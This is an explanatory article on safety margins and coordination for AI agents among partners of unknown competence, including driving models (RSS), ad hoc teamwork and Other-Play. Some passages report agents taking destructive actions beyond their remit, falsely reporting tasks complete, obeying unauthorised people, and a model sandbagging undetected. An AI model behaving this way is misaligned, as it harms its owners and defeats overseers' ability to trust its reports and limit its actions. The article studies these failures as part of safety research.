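# Safe behaviour for AI agents among agents of unequal and unknown competence

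## The problem and the three fields that study it

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Most such agents share their environment with people or other agents. An automated car shares the road with human drivers and with cars from other manufacturers, and a software agent that handles a company's purchases exchanges messages with agents that other companies built. Agents that share an environment and differ in skill, often without knowing by how much, form a mixed-capability population. The design problem is how one member should act when any of the others may be slower, weaker, stronger or of unknown ability.

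A cooking game shows the difficulty on a small scale. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and carry it to a counter. They earn the same reward for every soup. An agent trained through self-play, where its partner is a copy of itself, becomes very good at cooking with those copies.

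A person now takes the second cook's place, standing near a finished soup and a supply of dishes, while the agent faces a pot that is not yet full. Given the kitchen's layout, the best plan is for the person to fetch an onion and the agent to deliver the soup. The person goes for a dish instead. The agent's behaviour is suited to a partner who follows the best plan, so it keeps walking towards a dish of its own. Both cooks are now collecting dishes for one soup, and the pot is still short of an onion. Researchers still use these kitchens. For example, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports scores on all five of the original layouts.

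### Competence, conventions and goals

A stranger can differ from a copy in competence, in conventions or in goals, and each calls for a different response.

Competence is how reliably an agent does what the situation requires, regardless of its goals. Someone who crosses the kitchen slowly or forgets the pot is less competent. A convention is an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if both sides use it. In an *Overcooked* kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor, Carroll and colleagues noticed that self-play agents usually expected traffic to run in one direction, though either direction works. A competent person who doesn't follow this convention will still collide with the agent.

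An agent's goals are also separate from its competence and its knowledge of conventions. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, give the example of sharing travel with a friend, which makes sense if both are going to the same place but not if they are going in opposite directions. This is true even if the friend is an excellent driver who knows every custom of the road.

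An agent can easily mistake one shortfall for another. An agent that reads an unfamiliar convention as incompetence will take over work that its partner was doing well. If it reads incompetence as a conflict of goals, it may withhold help or retaliate, neither of which makes the partner more competent.

Incompetence also differs from hostility, although the damage can be the same. Carroll and colleagues show why with two small games. In the first, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and chooses a branch worth 3 points. The opponent blunders, and the agent gets 7. In the second, both players receive the same payoff, and the agent chooses a branch worth 8 if its partner plays well. The partner mistakenly makes the move an enemy would have chosen, and both get 1, the lowest payoff available.

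The difference between hostility and error matters mostly for the defence. A hostile agent looks for weak points and adapts when the defence changes, but threats and bargains may influence it. Errors aren't aimed at weak points and can't be deterred by threats, but they can cluster in a way that defeats ordinary precautions. Engineers of distributed computer systems call any arbitrary wrong output a Byzantine fault. They guard against such faults by running several machines and outvoting the faulty ones, on the assumption that the machines fail independently. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that this defence suits language models badly. A model that gives a fluent wrong answer is faithfully reporting a mistaken belief, and models with similar training tend to be mistaken about the same things, so a large majority can be wrong together.

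An agent also cannot treat every stranger as an enemy. Any oncoming car could swerve, and a driver who planned for that could not drive at all. The agent can instead keep a safety margin, which is distance, time, permission or reversibility held in reserve in case another agent makes a mistake. Traffic engineers can write such margins as formulas. The agent also needs a fallback action for when it cannot tell what is safe, such as braking or asking a person.

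### Traffic, ad hoc teams and first meetings

Three research fields have worked on parts of this problem, largely with different tools. Each holds some of the three differences fixed to study the rest.

Traffic researchers study mixed autonomy, in which automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues introduced the term in *Flow* (2017) because existing tools mostly covered either a few automated cars that hardly affect the traffic around them or roads where every car is automated. The long transition in between is harder to analyse because the designer controls only some of the vehicles, sees only part of the road and has no exact model of the human drivers.

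The standard settings are small simulated networks, such as a single-lane ring, a figure eight, an intersection and a merge. The ring is popular because human drivers on it produce stop-and-go waves even without an obstacle. A line of vehicles has string stability if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the line. Human traffic often lacks this stability, so Wu and colleagues object to using a human driver as the benchmark. They judge an automated car by how the whole system performs, for instance by the average speed of all vehicles.

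Traffic researchers can rely on physics, common rules and the fact that everyone's movements are visible. The standard IEEE 2846-2022 turns this into explicit assumptions. According to *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023), it sets out which bounds a designer must assume on other road users' speed, acceleration, braking and heading in each driving situation. The bounds cover behaviour that is physically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a car following another, the only bound needed is the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. Traffic rules further narrow the behaviour to expect, though people follow them loosely. Drivers' competence varies a great deal, but physics limits how much harm a bad driver can do in the next second, and drivers with different destinations still share an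 interest in not crashing.

The assumptions in the standard for automated driving systems (ADS), written by the IEEE Working Group for ADS Behavioral Safety, do not cover errors of perception and prediction, and the standard does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

Ad hoc teamwork studies how an agent can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without common rules, prior agreement or joint training. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) founded the field with a challenge to other researchers. In its opening example, a cyclist in a foreign park falls and is badly hurt, and several strangers with no common language run over to help. They have to divide the work without knowing who has a phone, who has trained in first aid or who can run fast.

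Their standard setting is the pick-up soccer game, where a good player goes to the ball more often among weaker strangers but looks for a supporting role among stronger ones. To compare two candidate agents, Stone and colleagues propose removing a random member from a team that already works and trying each candidate in that place. After many such trials, the better candidate is the one whose teams have the higher total score. To test fairly how an agent plays with strangers, the remaining players should be held-out partners, which the agent never met in training. In level-based foraging, another common setting, an agent's skill is a number called its level. Each piece of fruit also has a level, and a group can pick it only if the members' levels add up to at least that number.

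Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, reduce the field's assumptions to three. The agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it cannot reprogram its teammates, and everyone works towards a common objective. Teammates may also have private aims, so long as these do not conflict with the common one. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) makes the same three assumptions. Taylor-Davies and colleagues point out that in practice most researchers go further and give every agent an identical reward.

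Much of the work also assumes that the agent has time to observe its partners. The agent often starts with a list of partner types, each a hypothesis about how another agent behaves, including how skilled it is, and updates how likely it thinks each type is as evidence comes in.

Work on ad hoc teamwork also assumes that teammates have some minimum competence, an assumption that gets less attention than it deserves. Stone and colleagues count a teammate as competent if it can belong to some team *B* whose expected score on the task *d* reaches a minimum, E[*s*(*B*, *d*)] ≥ *s*<sub>min</sub>, and they choose teammates for their test teams accordingly. A teammate that meets this standard may still be slow or ignorant, but there is no assurance that a stranger on an open network meets it at all.

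Zero-shot coordination studies independently developed agents that must coordinate at their first meeting, with no time to watch each other beforehand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate it with two strangers and ten identical levers. Each pulls one lever without knowing the other's choice, and they score a point if the levers match. Copies that practised together will already have settled on a lever, but two strangers can only guess, and they will match one time in ten.

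The paper then asks what designers in different firms could sensibly agree on if they cannot agree on the strategies themselves. Its answer is a learning rule, a general procedure for training an agent on any game, which each firm applies separately. The motivating example is cars from different manufacturers. The usual test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints. Researchers evaluate agents in cross-play, which pairs an agent with one that was trained or built separately.

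Zero-shot coordination rests on strict assumptions. Both agents receive the same reward, both know the game, and neither can revise its strategy after they meet. Hu and colleagues also assume that the partner's designers were preparing for this kind of encounter. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork. The rewards fit that description, but the partners are quite different, because a zero-shot partner is well trained and well intentioned and lacks only the convention. The setting therefore isolates the problem of conventions, but it is a poor guide to dealing with incompetent partners.

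### How language-model agents differ

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools or messages to pursue a goal. It might search files, run code, send an email or hand part of a job to another agent. None of the three sets of assumptions fits such agents very well.

A car needs time and distance to cause harm, and other drivers can see it coming. An AI agent's tool calls have no physical limit like a car's maximum braking rate, and a single command can delete a folder about as fast as it can list its contents. Other agents also can't see much of the work. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a manager agent that assigns tasks to human and AI workers. The manager sees the plan and the messages, but it may not see the workers' detailed logs or the contents of the documents they produce.

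An agent also can't be sure that other agents share its goals. Masters and colleagues give each worker its own reward in their model, so a worker can put its own task ahead of the whole project. Pure cooperation, in which all rewards are equal, is a special case of that model. It would be odd to assume pure cooperation between agents that work for different companies.

These agents look better equipped to handle conventions, since they can write to each other in ordinary language. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, expect them to depend on this ability, because a fixed protocol can't cover every situation or be forced on agents that belong to several parties. But text has its own conventions. If one agent writes "(1,2)" for row 1, column 2, another may read it as column 1, row 2, and both will think they have understood. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026),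 in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, add that agents can use the wording of a task to coordinate, as well as its rules and payoffs. However, two agents may not pick the same cue.

Language-model agents can also meet exact copies of themselves, which human drivers never do. A developer may run dozens of instances of one model on the same job, and Hayler and colleagues note that companies may tune a model to work well with its own instances. In these cases, self-play matches part of the real deployment. However, copies share the same blind spots, so a second opinion from a copy is less useful than it appears.

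The hardest difference concerns ability. Agents that offer services to other agents publish descriptions of their skills, and Mittal observes that current protocols list a skill as simply present or absent, with no field for how often the work comes out right. The owner can replace the underlying model without changing the description. Asking the agent itself helps less than one would hope:

- Overconfidence about success is common, according to Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, and *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) warns against trusting agents' own assessments.
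- What models say about their own behaviour is largely generic and a weak guide to what they will do, as *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues.
- Ability can also stay hidden. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert behaviour, includes sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in its evaluations, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a current model that can do it undetected when researchers tell it to.

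All this affects reliance, which means using another agent's work or expected action without checking it. In Mittal's example, one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, and each does its part correctly 85% of the time. If every part must be right, the final result is right with probability 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%. It can be wrong without any agent having reported a problem.

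### When a lesson carries over

The older research can still be useful, but because of these differences, its advice needs checking before anyone applies it to language-model agents. A lesson carries over only if its underlying assumption also holds for these agents, or if experiments with them show the same effect.

Whether an assumption holds often depends on how people set the agents up. Rules for following distance assume a limit on how suddenly the other vehicle can brake. A language-model agent with full access to a company's files has no comparable limit, but one with read-only access does, because it cannot delete anything however badly it errs. Methods that estimate a partner's skill from its past actions assume that the partner stays the same. That may be reasonable within one session but not over a month in which the owner swaps the model.

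The learning rule from zero-shot coordination is a less obvious case, because companies do not train their language models on a common rule for coordination. Hayler and colleagues propose instead giving every agent a short written statement of coordination principles in its instructions. This resembles the original idea, but a model may misread or ignore the statement, so only experiments can show how well the substitute works.

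Experiments also have limits, because they usually test particular models in small games. Hayler and colleagues call success in their simplified tasks necessary but not sufficient for real-world coordination. Failing such a task is therefore fairly strong evidence that agents are not ready for harder ones, while succeeding is weaker evidence that they are, especially when all the partners were competent and had the same goal.

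## Keeping a safety margin before anything is known about the others

An automated car that comes up behind an unfamiliar driver has to choose a following distance straight away. It hasn't yet seen the driver brake or steer, and if it waited for evidence of the driver's competence, the first evidence might be a crash. The car therefore needs a margin that works without any knowledge of that driver.

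No safety margin can prevent every crash, since a car surrounded by others can't stop them from swerving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye therefore set the more modest target of a car that never causes a crash and is careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

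They take this standard from the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law that deals with compensation for harm. People whose actions could hurt others must take reasonable care, and courts work out case by case what is reasonable. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, turns one reading of that duty into formulas. It starts from five everyday rules:

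- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something that others give you, not something you take.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

### How RSS sets the following distance

Two cars are travelling in one lane, the rear one at speed *v*<sub>r</sub> and the front one at *v*<sub>f</sub>. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate *b*<sub>max</sub>. The rear car may be speeding up at a rate *a* during its response time *ρ*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*<sub>min</sub> until it stops.

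During the response time the rear car covers *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*², and it ends at speed *v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*. A car that brakes steadily at rate *b* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. Adding the two stages gives the rear car's total distance. The front car also moves forward while it brakes, by *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>), so the gap only has to cover the difference:

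*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>), or zero if this is negative.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough because RSS assumes that the rear car brakes more gently than the front one. Once the front car is slower, it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

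Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *a* = 2, *b*<sub>min</sub> = 4 and *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 m/s². The table compares a quick response with a slow one.

| Part of the distance | Response of 0.5 s | Response of 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at the initial speed before braking | 10.0 m | 30.0 m |
| Extra travel from speeding up | 0.3 m | 2.3 m |
| Braking to a stop | 55.1 m | 66.1 m |
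| Less the front car's stopping distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Gap needed | about 40 m | about 73 m |

The slower response adds 33 m. The car would cover only 20 m of that in the extra second at its original speed. Most of the rest is extra braking distance, because the car speeds up for longer and has to brake from 23 m/s instead of 21.

Braun (2018) explains in *Minimum safe distance* that an early version of the paper mistakenly treated the rear car as travelling at its top speed for the whole response time. This erred on the safe side, making the gap too long by ½*aρ*², which is 0.25 m in the quick case and 2.25 m in the slow one. Braun also points out that a car which keeps exactly the minimum distance ends up touching the one in front, and suggests that lawmakers add a fixed allowance.

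In the formula, *b*<sub>max</sub> reflects the front driver's competence. An attentive driver sees trouble early and seldom needs to brake hard, while a distracted one may brake hard at the last moment. The follower's competence is reflected in *ρ* (how quickly it reacts) and *b*<sub>min</sub> (how hard it can be relied on to brake). An automated car can measure its own *ρ* and *b*<sub>min</sub>, but it has to assume a value of *b*<sub>max</sub> for the driver ahead.

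The safe distance is paired with a required reaction, called the proper response in RSS. When the gap falls below *d*<sub>min</sub>, the situation counts as dangerous. Until the gap is safe again, the rear car must brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder, starting within its response time, and must stay stopped if it comes to a stop. The proof that this works goes step by step through time. The car starts in a safe situation. If a danger arises, the proper response brings the car either back to a safe gap or to a stop without a collision, and the same argument then applies to the next danger.

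*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked version of the proof for motion along the lane, made with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous movement. It also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and uses monitors to detect where a driving simulator departs from the model. Such checking removes doubt about the algebra, but it can't establish that real drivers stay within *b*<sub>max</sub>.

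Sideways movement needs its own safe distance, with a small allowance because no car holds a perfectly straight line. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both along the road and across it. In RSS, the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts in from the next lane, the sideways distance became unsafe last, and the drifting car has to stop drifting. If a car closes in from behind in the same lane, the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, and the car behind has to brake.

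The last of the five rules deals with drivers who do not do their part. If the drifting car keeps coming, the other car predicts that it will continue as it is, and looks for a way to brake or steer clear. The other car must avoid the collision if it can do so without breaking its duties towards the remaining cars. An agent following RSS therefore compensates for others' incompetence, but never by passing the danger on to a third party.

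### The car behind

RSS does not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered such a duty but left it out because the car in front might be braking at the same moment, and the duty to speed up would then contradict the duty to brake. Without it, a car can work out its duty towards each neighbour separately and obey the strictest, which keeps both the computation and the proof manageable.

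As a result, a car can set the gap ahead of it but not the gap behind. It can still influence how dangerous the rear gap is, because the follower's safe distance depends on how hard the car brakes. With the other numbers as before, a human follower with a response time of 1.5 s needs 73 m if the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², but only 48 m if it brakes at 4 m/s².

The automated car can brake gently only if it has left enough room ahead. With a gap of 40 m and a response time of 0.5 s, it never has to brake harder than 4 m/s² under the assumptions of the example. A car with excellent brakes could follow at 13 m and still stop in time by braking at 8 m/s², but the driver behind would then find it much harder to stop in time. A large gap in front therefore also protects the car from a poor driver behind, and braking early helps further because the follower starts responding sooner. These comparisons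 come from the RSS formula, not from road measurements.

*Vision Zero* (2019) extends Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to cars with human drivers by having an assistance system brake preventively. Its mathematical guarantee holds when all agents comply with RSS, so a single careful car can't obtain the full guarantee on its own.

### What counts as foreseeable behaviour

The formula depends on *b*<sub>max</sub>, the assumed limit on how hard the car ahead can brake. If this value is too low, a driver who brakes harder than assumed can cause a crash even though the follower obeyed every rule, while a value that is too high makes the follower leave a larger gap than necessary. In the example with a response time of 0.5 s, assuming at most 6 m/s² shortens the gap from 40 m to 32 m. With no upper limit, the follower has to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, and the gap grows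 to 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should fix these values, since the values determine what drivers may expect of one another.

The standard IEEE 2846 is only a partial solution because it doesn't supply the numbers for its bounds. Certad and colleagues extracted numbers for four situations from recordings of real traffic. A guide to applying the standard followed in April 2025, and IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment that covers more situations and kinds of road user. All eight voting members of the working group are companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, while regulators occasionally attend as observers. These firms know the problem well, but they benefit commercially from assumptions that let their cars drive briskly.

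In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require such systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) circulated one part of the package, a draft regulation on vehicle approval, on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months.

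The new rules do not define the competent driver numerically. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring after release. A British proposal of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the standard of a "competent and careful human driver". Two manufacturers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same unknown road user.

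UN Regulation 157, an older and more specific rule for automated lane keeping, sets minimum time gaps that rise with speed, from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, according to the copy on Lexploria, a legal research site. At 60 km/h the gap is 26.7 m, fairly close to the distance of about 30 m that RSS gives with the example's numbers and a response time of 0.5 s. But the regulation's gap depends only on the automated car's own speed, while the RSS gap also grows when the car ahead is slower.

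Regulation 157 also contains two computer models of a competent and careful driver, which help to decide whether a person could have prevented a given crash. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models against 38 near-crashes recorded in a large American study of everyday driving. In each, a slower car had cut in. The researchers reconstructed the events, removed the human driver's braking and let each model take over. Without any driver reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

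One of the models works with fixed thresholds. It detects a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, waits 1.15 s, and brakes if a collision is less than 2 s away. It reacted in 34 of the events and was later than the human driver in 27 of them. Across all 34, its median reaction was half a second later than the driver's. It crashed in three events that the real drivers had survived. In all three the other car moved sideways quickly, and the model could not react any sooner to a faster cut-in.

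The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the risk. It had no crashes, but it braked before the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five of them. It once braked for a car still two lanes away.

A model that reacts too late sets the bar for approval too low, because an automated car can match it and still crash where an attentive person would not. An overly cautious model can make a crash look preventable when no person could have prevented it, which penalises a good system. The sample favours the human drivers, since a near-crash is by definition a crash that someone avoided, but only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes, so the bias is probably small. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues believe that the group was no better than average. A competent and careful driver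 should have beaten the threshold model by more than these drivers did.

### A gap that is safe only among equals

Automated cars react faster than people, so designers often expect them to follow more closely. Whether that is safe depends on who is in front. Yagyu encountered this problem in *Behavior-rule dependence of capacity gains and hysteresis suppression* while simulating mixed traffic with a cellular automaton, a model that divides the road into cells and time into steps. Each cell holds at most one car. At every step, all cars move at once, each by a number of cells that depends on its speed and the free cells ahead. Human drivers also slow down at random half of the time.

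Under the ordinary rule, the follower keeps one cell in reserve. If the car ahead is four cells away, the follower moves at most three, so it stops short of that car's cell. Modellers often represent the better reactions of automated cars by dropping that reserve. The follower may then move all four cells, into the cell that the car ahead occupied at the start of the step. If the car ahead doesn't move during that step, both cars end up in the same cell.

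Yagyu found no collisions at any traffic density tested when all the cars were automated. In one mixed population, where one kind of car outnumbered the other four to one, cars overlapped in 2,515 of 3,000 time steps. The shortened gap depended on the car ahead moving, a condition that fails when a human driver slows at random. Yagyu therefore kept the one-cell reserve for every car.

This is a flaw in a simplified model, and real automated cars have sensors that detect whether the car ahead has moved. Yagyu presents it as a warning to other modellers, and the model's collisions can't be read as a crash rate for real cars. But other flaws could stay hidden in the same way. A developer who tests a new agent among copies of itself would find no collisions and might conclude that the margin is unnecessary.

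### Crash records of driverless cars

Results from real roads would be the best check on this, but they accumulate slowly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal crashes at about one per million hours of human driving. At that rate, it takes about 30 million miles to gather evidence that an automated car is as safe as a human driver, and about 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer. Any change to the planning software would in principle mean driving those miles again.

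Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared sooner. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. Up to January 2025, the Waymo cars had significantly fewer crashes with a reported injury. The largest reduction was 96%, for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent for Waymo than for human drivers. An earlier comparison by the same team, over 7.1 million miles, found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.8 for human drivers.

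The researchers work for Waymo, although the crash reports come from a federal database. The comparison covers the whole system, from sensors to route choice, so it doesn't show whether following distance or any other single margin produced the result.

Other drivers' mistakes make up much of what remains. In Waymo's first million miles without a driver, Victor and colleagues (2023) counted 20 contacts of any kind, most of them minor. In just over half, a human driver hit a stationary Waymo car. The sample is small and old, and not all of these were rear-end collisions, but the result fits the limit in RSS that a stationary car can do very little about someone who drives into it.

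### The cost of caution

An agent that assumes the worst of everyone can need a margin so large that no safe action is left. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe how this happens to a robot crossing a crowd. Its planner predicts each pedestrian's path separately, and the further ahead it predicts, the wider the area in which each person might be. In a dense crowd these areas soon cover every route, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, although people walk through the same crowd without trouble. Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem.

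Trautman and Krause argue that more accurate predictions, the remedy earlier work had pursued, don't address the cause. If people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it will find no opening even with a perfect forecast of where each would walk in its absence. Pedestrians get through because they make room for each other, and a planner that predicts them one at a time can't represent this.

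Their alternative predicts the robot's path jointly with everyone else's. It begins with a separate probability distribution for each path and then lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close. In the combinations that remain likely, both sides give way a little, and the robot follows its own part of the most likely one. On recordings of pedestrians outside a building, this planner performed about as well as the people themselves or better. Recorded people can't react to a robot, but Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, later sent a real one through a busy university cafeteria 488 times. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of the joint planner.

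Caution can reduce safety as well as speed. Joint prediction keeps the robot from freezing by assuming that others are competent enough to notice it and willing to step aside, but someone looking at a phone may do neither.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because a car following it would block traffic. Under RSS, a car may expect others to respond, but only after a stated response time and with moderate braking. A car could therefore use joint prediction to choose among plans and RSS to rule out any that require more from a stranger than RSS allows. This combination is an inference from the two lines of work.

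Excess caution also causes problems for other road users. In Yagyu's simulation, automated cars that followed a standard rule with settings taken from human drivers cut the road's maximum flow by almost a fifth compared with human drivers alone, even when only a quarter of the cars were automated. Doubling the automated cars' acceleration and braking raised the maximum flow above the human-only level. When all cars were automated, setting a shorter gap without improving the brakes reduced the flow further. The simulation's coarse grid exaggerates some of these effects, but they suggest that improving control is a sounder way to recover road space than reducing the safety margin. Predictable caution also encourages people to push in front of cautious cars, and stopping can itself cause harm, as it did when driverless cars stalled during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025.

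### Margins for language-model agents

The quantities in the RSS formula have rough counterparts for a language-model agent. Response time corresponds to how much the agent does before anyone notices a mistake. The rear car's braking corresponds to how quickly the agent or its owner can halt the work and undo it. The assumed braking of the car ahead corresponds to the worst thing another agent can do in one step. This comparison is an inference and doesn't give a formula for a safe gap, but it suggests three kinds of safety margin: reversible steps, narrow permissions and commitments made in stages.

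Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, recorded what can happen without a safety margin. They ran six agents for two weeks on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts, a shared chat server, lasting memory and unrestricted access to the command line. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers interacted with them, some as ordinary users and some trying to break them. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to each other. One agent that was supposed to keep a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client, and it did not reliably check whether the secret was gone.

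An agent that can't tell whether a stranger's request is sound can choose a reversible step, such as moving a file to an archive instead of deleting it, editing a copy, or saving a message as a draft. If the stranger turns out to be wrong, the owner can restore the old state. When a step can't be undone, such as sending someone a password, the agent needs its safety margin beforehand, usually in the form of a person's approval.

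Permissions limit damage in advance. The software in this experiment lets an owner grant access to selected services only, for instance to read a calendar but not change it. The owner can therefore decide exactly what a stranger's request can trigger, which is an advantage over a driver, who has to guess how hard a stranger will brake.

A car that obeys the strictest of its RSS duties satisfies them all, but checking an agent's permissions one at a time can miss a risk. Permission to read confidential files and permission to send external email may each be reasonable for its own task, yet an agent that holds both could leak the files. Its owner therefore has to examine all its permissions together.

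When an agent can't avoid depending on a stranger, it can limit its losses by committing in stages. Suppose it buys data from an unknown supplier in batches worth £100 and checks each batch before paying for the next. One bad batch then costs £100. If the agent finds the fault only after making two more payments, the loss is £300, so an agent that checks slowly should buy smaller batches. A supplier that delivers well on small orders may still fail on a large or different one, so early success justifies only a gradual increase.

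The check also has to examine the work itself. In several cases Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the computer showed that it was not. If a buyer releases the next payment based on such a report, dividing the order into stages gives no protection.

None of this tests the three measures. Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures under broad permissions, and one clear example is enough to show that a failure can happen. Their results make a good case for narrower permissions and reversible steps, but they don't show how many of the failures these precautions would have prevented or how much useful work the precautions would have blocked.

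The experiment does contain a software version of the freezing robot. Even when told to act independently, the agents tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions. They hesitated over routine work but still took destructive actions elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues say this was partly because the agents could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. An owner therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's own doubts to trigger the fallback action. A fixed rule is safer, such as requiring approval for every irreversible step, however confident the agent appears, and letting it take reversible steps freely.

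A car can usually fall back on braking to a standstill, but an agent that halts between sending a payment and recording the order leaves an inconsistency for someone else to fix. It is better to choose stopping points in advance, at moments when the work is in a consistent state. A fallback can also be an action, such as a move in some signalling games that earns a modest payoff whatever the partner meant.

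## Acting without conventions that strangers may not share

Distance, narrow permissions and reversible steps protect an agent when another agent makes a mistake. They do less when two competent agents misunderstand each other, for instance when one gives a hint and the other reads it differently. An agent can reduce that risk by not relying on conventions that a stranger may not know. The drawback is that conventions also help agents work together quickly.

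### How self-play produces private conventions

In Hanabi, the players share a score of up to 25 points and can give only a few hints, so they do better when each hint conveys more than its literal content. At the start of self-play, both copies of the network act almost at random. One copy may happen to hint at red slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable. Because the partner is the same network, it can learn to play its newest card after such a hint. This raises the team's score, so training reinforces both the hint and the response. In another training run, training reinforces a different chance pattern, and the same hint comes to mean something else.

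Hu and colleagues found two such agents that could not understand each other. One hinted at a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the other took this as an instruction to play the second card.

Cross-play exposes these habits. Many games have two different roles, such as giving a hint and acting on it, and an agent may be good at only one of them. Hayler and colleagues therefore define the cross-play score of agents *i* and *j* as the average over both ways of assigning the roles:

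XP(*i*, *j*) = ½ (E[*J*(*i*<sub>1</sub>, *j*<sub>2</sub>)] + E[*J*(*j*<sub>1</sub>, *i*<sub>2</sub>)])

Here *J* is the joint score of a game, *i*<sub>1</sub> is agent *i* in the first role, and E is the average over chance events and the agents' random choices. The self-play score is E[*J*(*i*<sub>1</sub>, *i*<sub>2</sub>)]. The gap between the self-play and cross-play scores shows how much of an agent's success depends on being paired with itself. The self-play agents that Hu and colleagues trained on Hanabi in 2020 scored 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

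### Other-Play

To show how an agent could avoid such habits, Hu and colleagues change their ten-lever game so that one lever is worth 0.9 points and the other nine are still worth 1. Self-play agents still settle on one of the nine, so two that trained separately match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If both pick the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 points every time.

The nine levers are symmetric, which means that swapping their labels leaves the game unchanged. Nothing in the payoffs can therefore single out one of them. Other-Play, the learning rule that Hu and colleagues propose, uses this fact in training:

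1. The designer lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged.
2. Before each practice game, the training program shuffles the labels separately for each copy, using relabellings from the list.
3. The copies then learn from their joint score as usual.

An agent that has settled on "the third lever" now chooses a different lever from its copy eight times out of nine. Only the 0.9 lever pays off reliably. Self-play looks for the strategy π that maximises *J*(π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>), and Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(π<sub>1</sub>, φ(π<sub>2</sub>)) over all relabellings φ on the list. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) arrives at the same lever by allowing only strategies that treat symmetric options alike.

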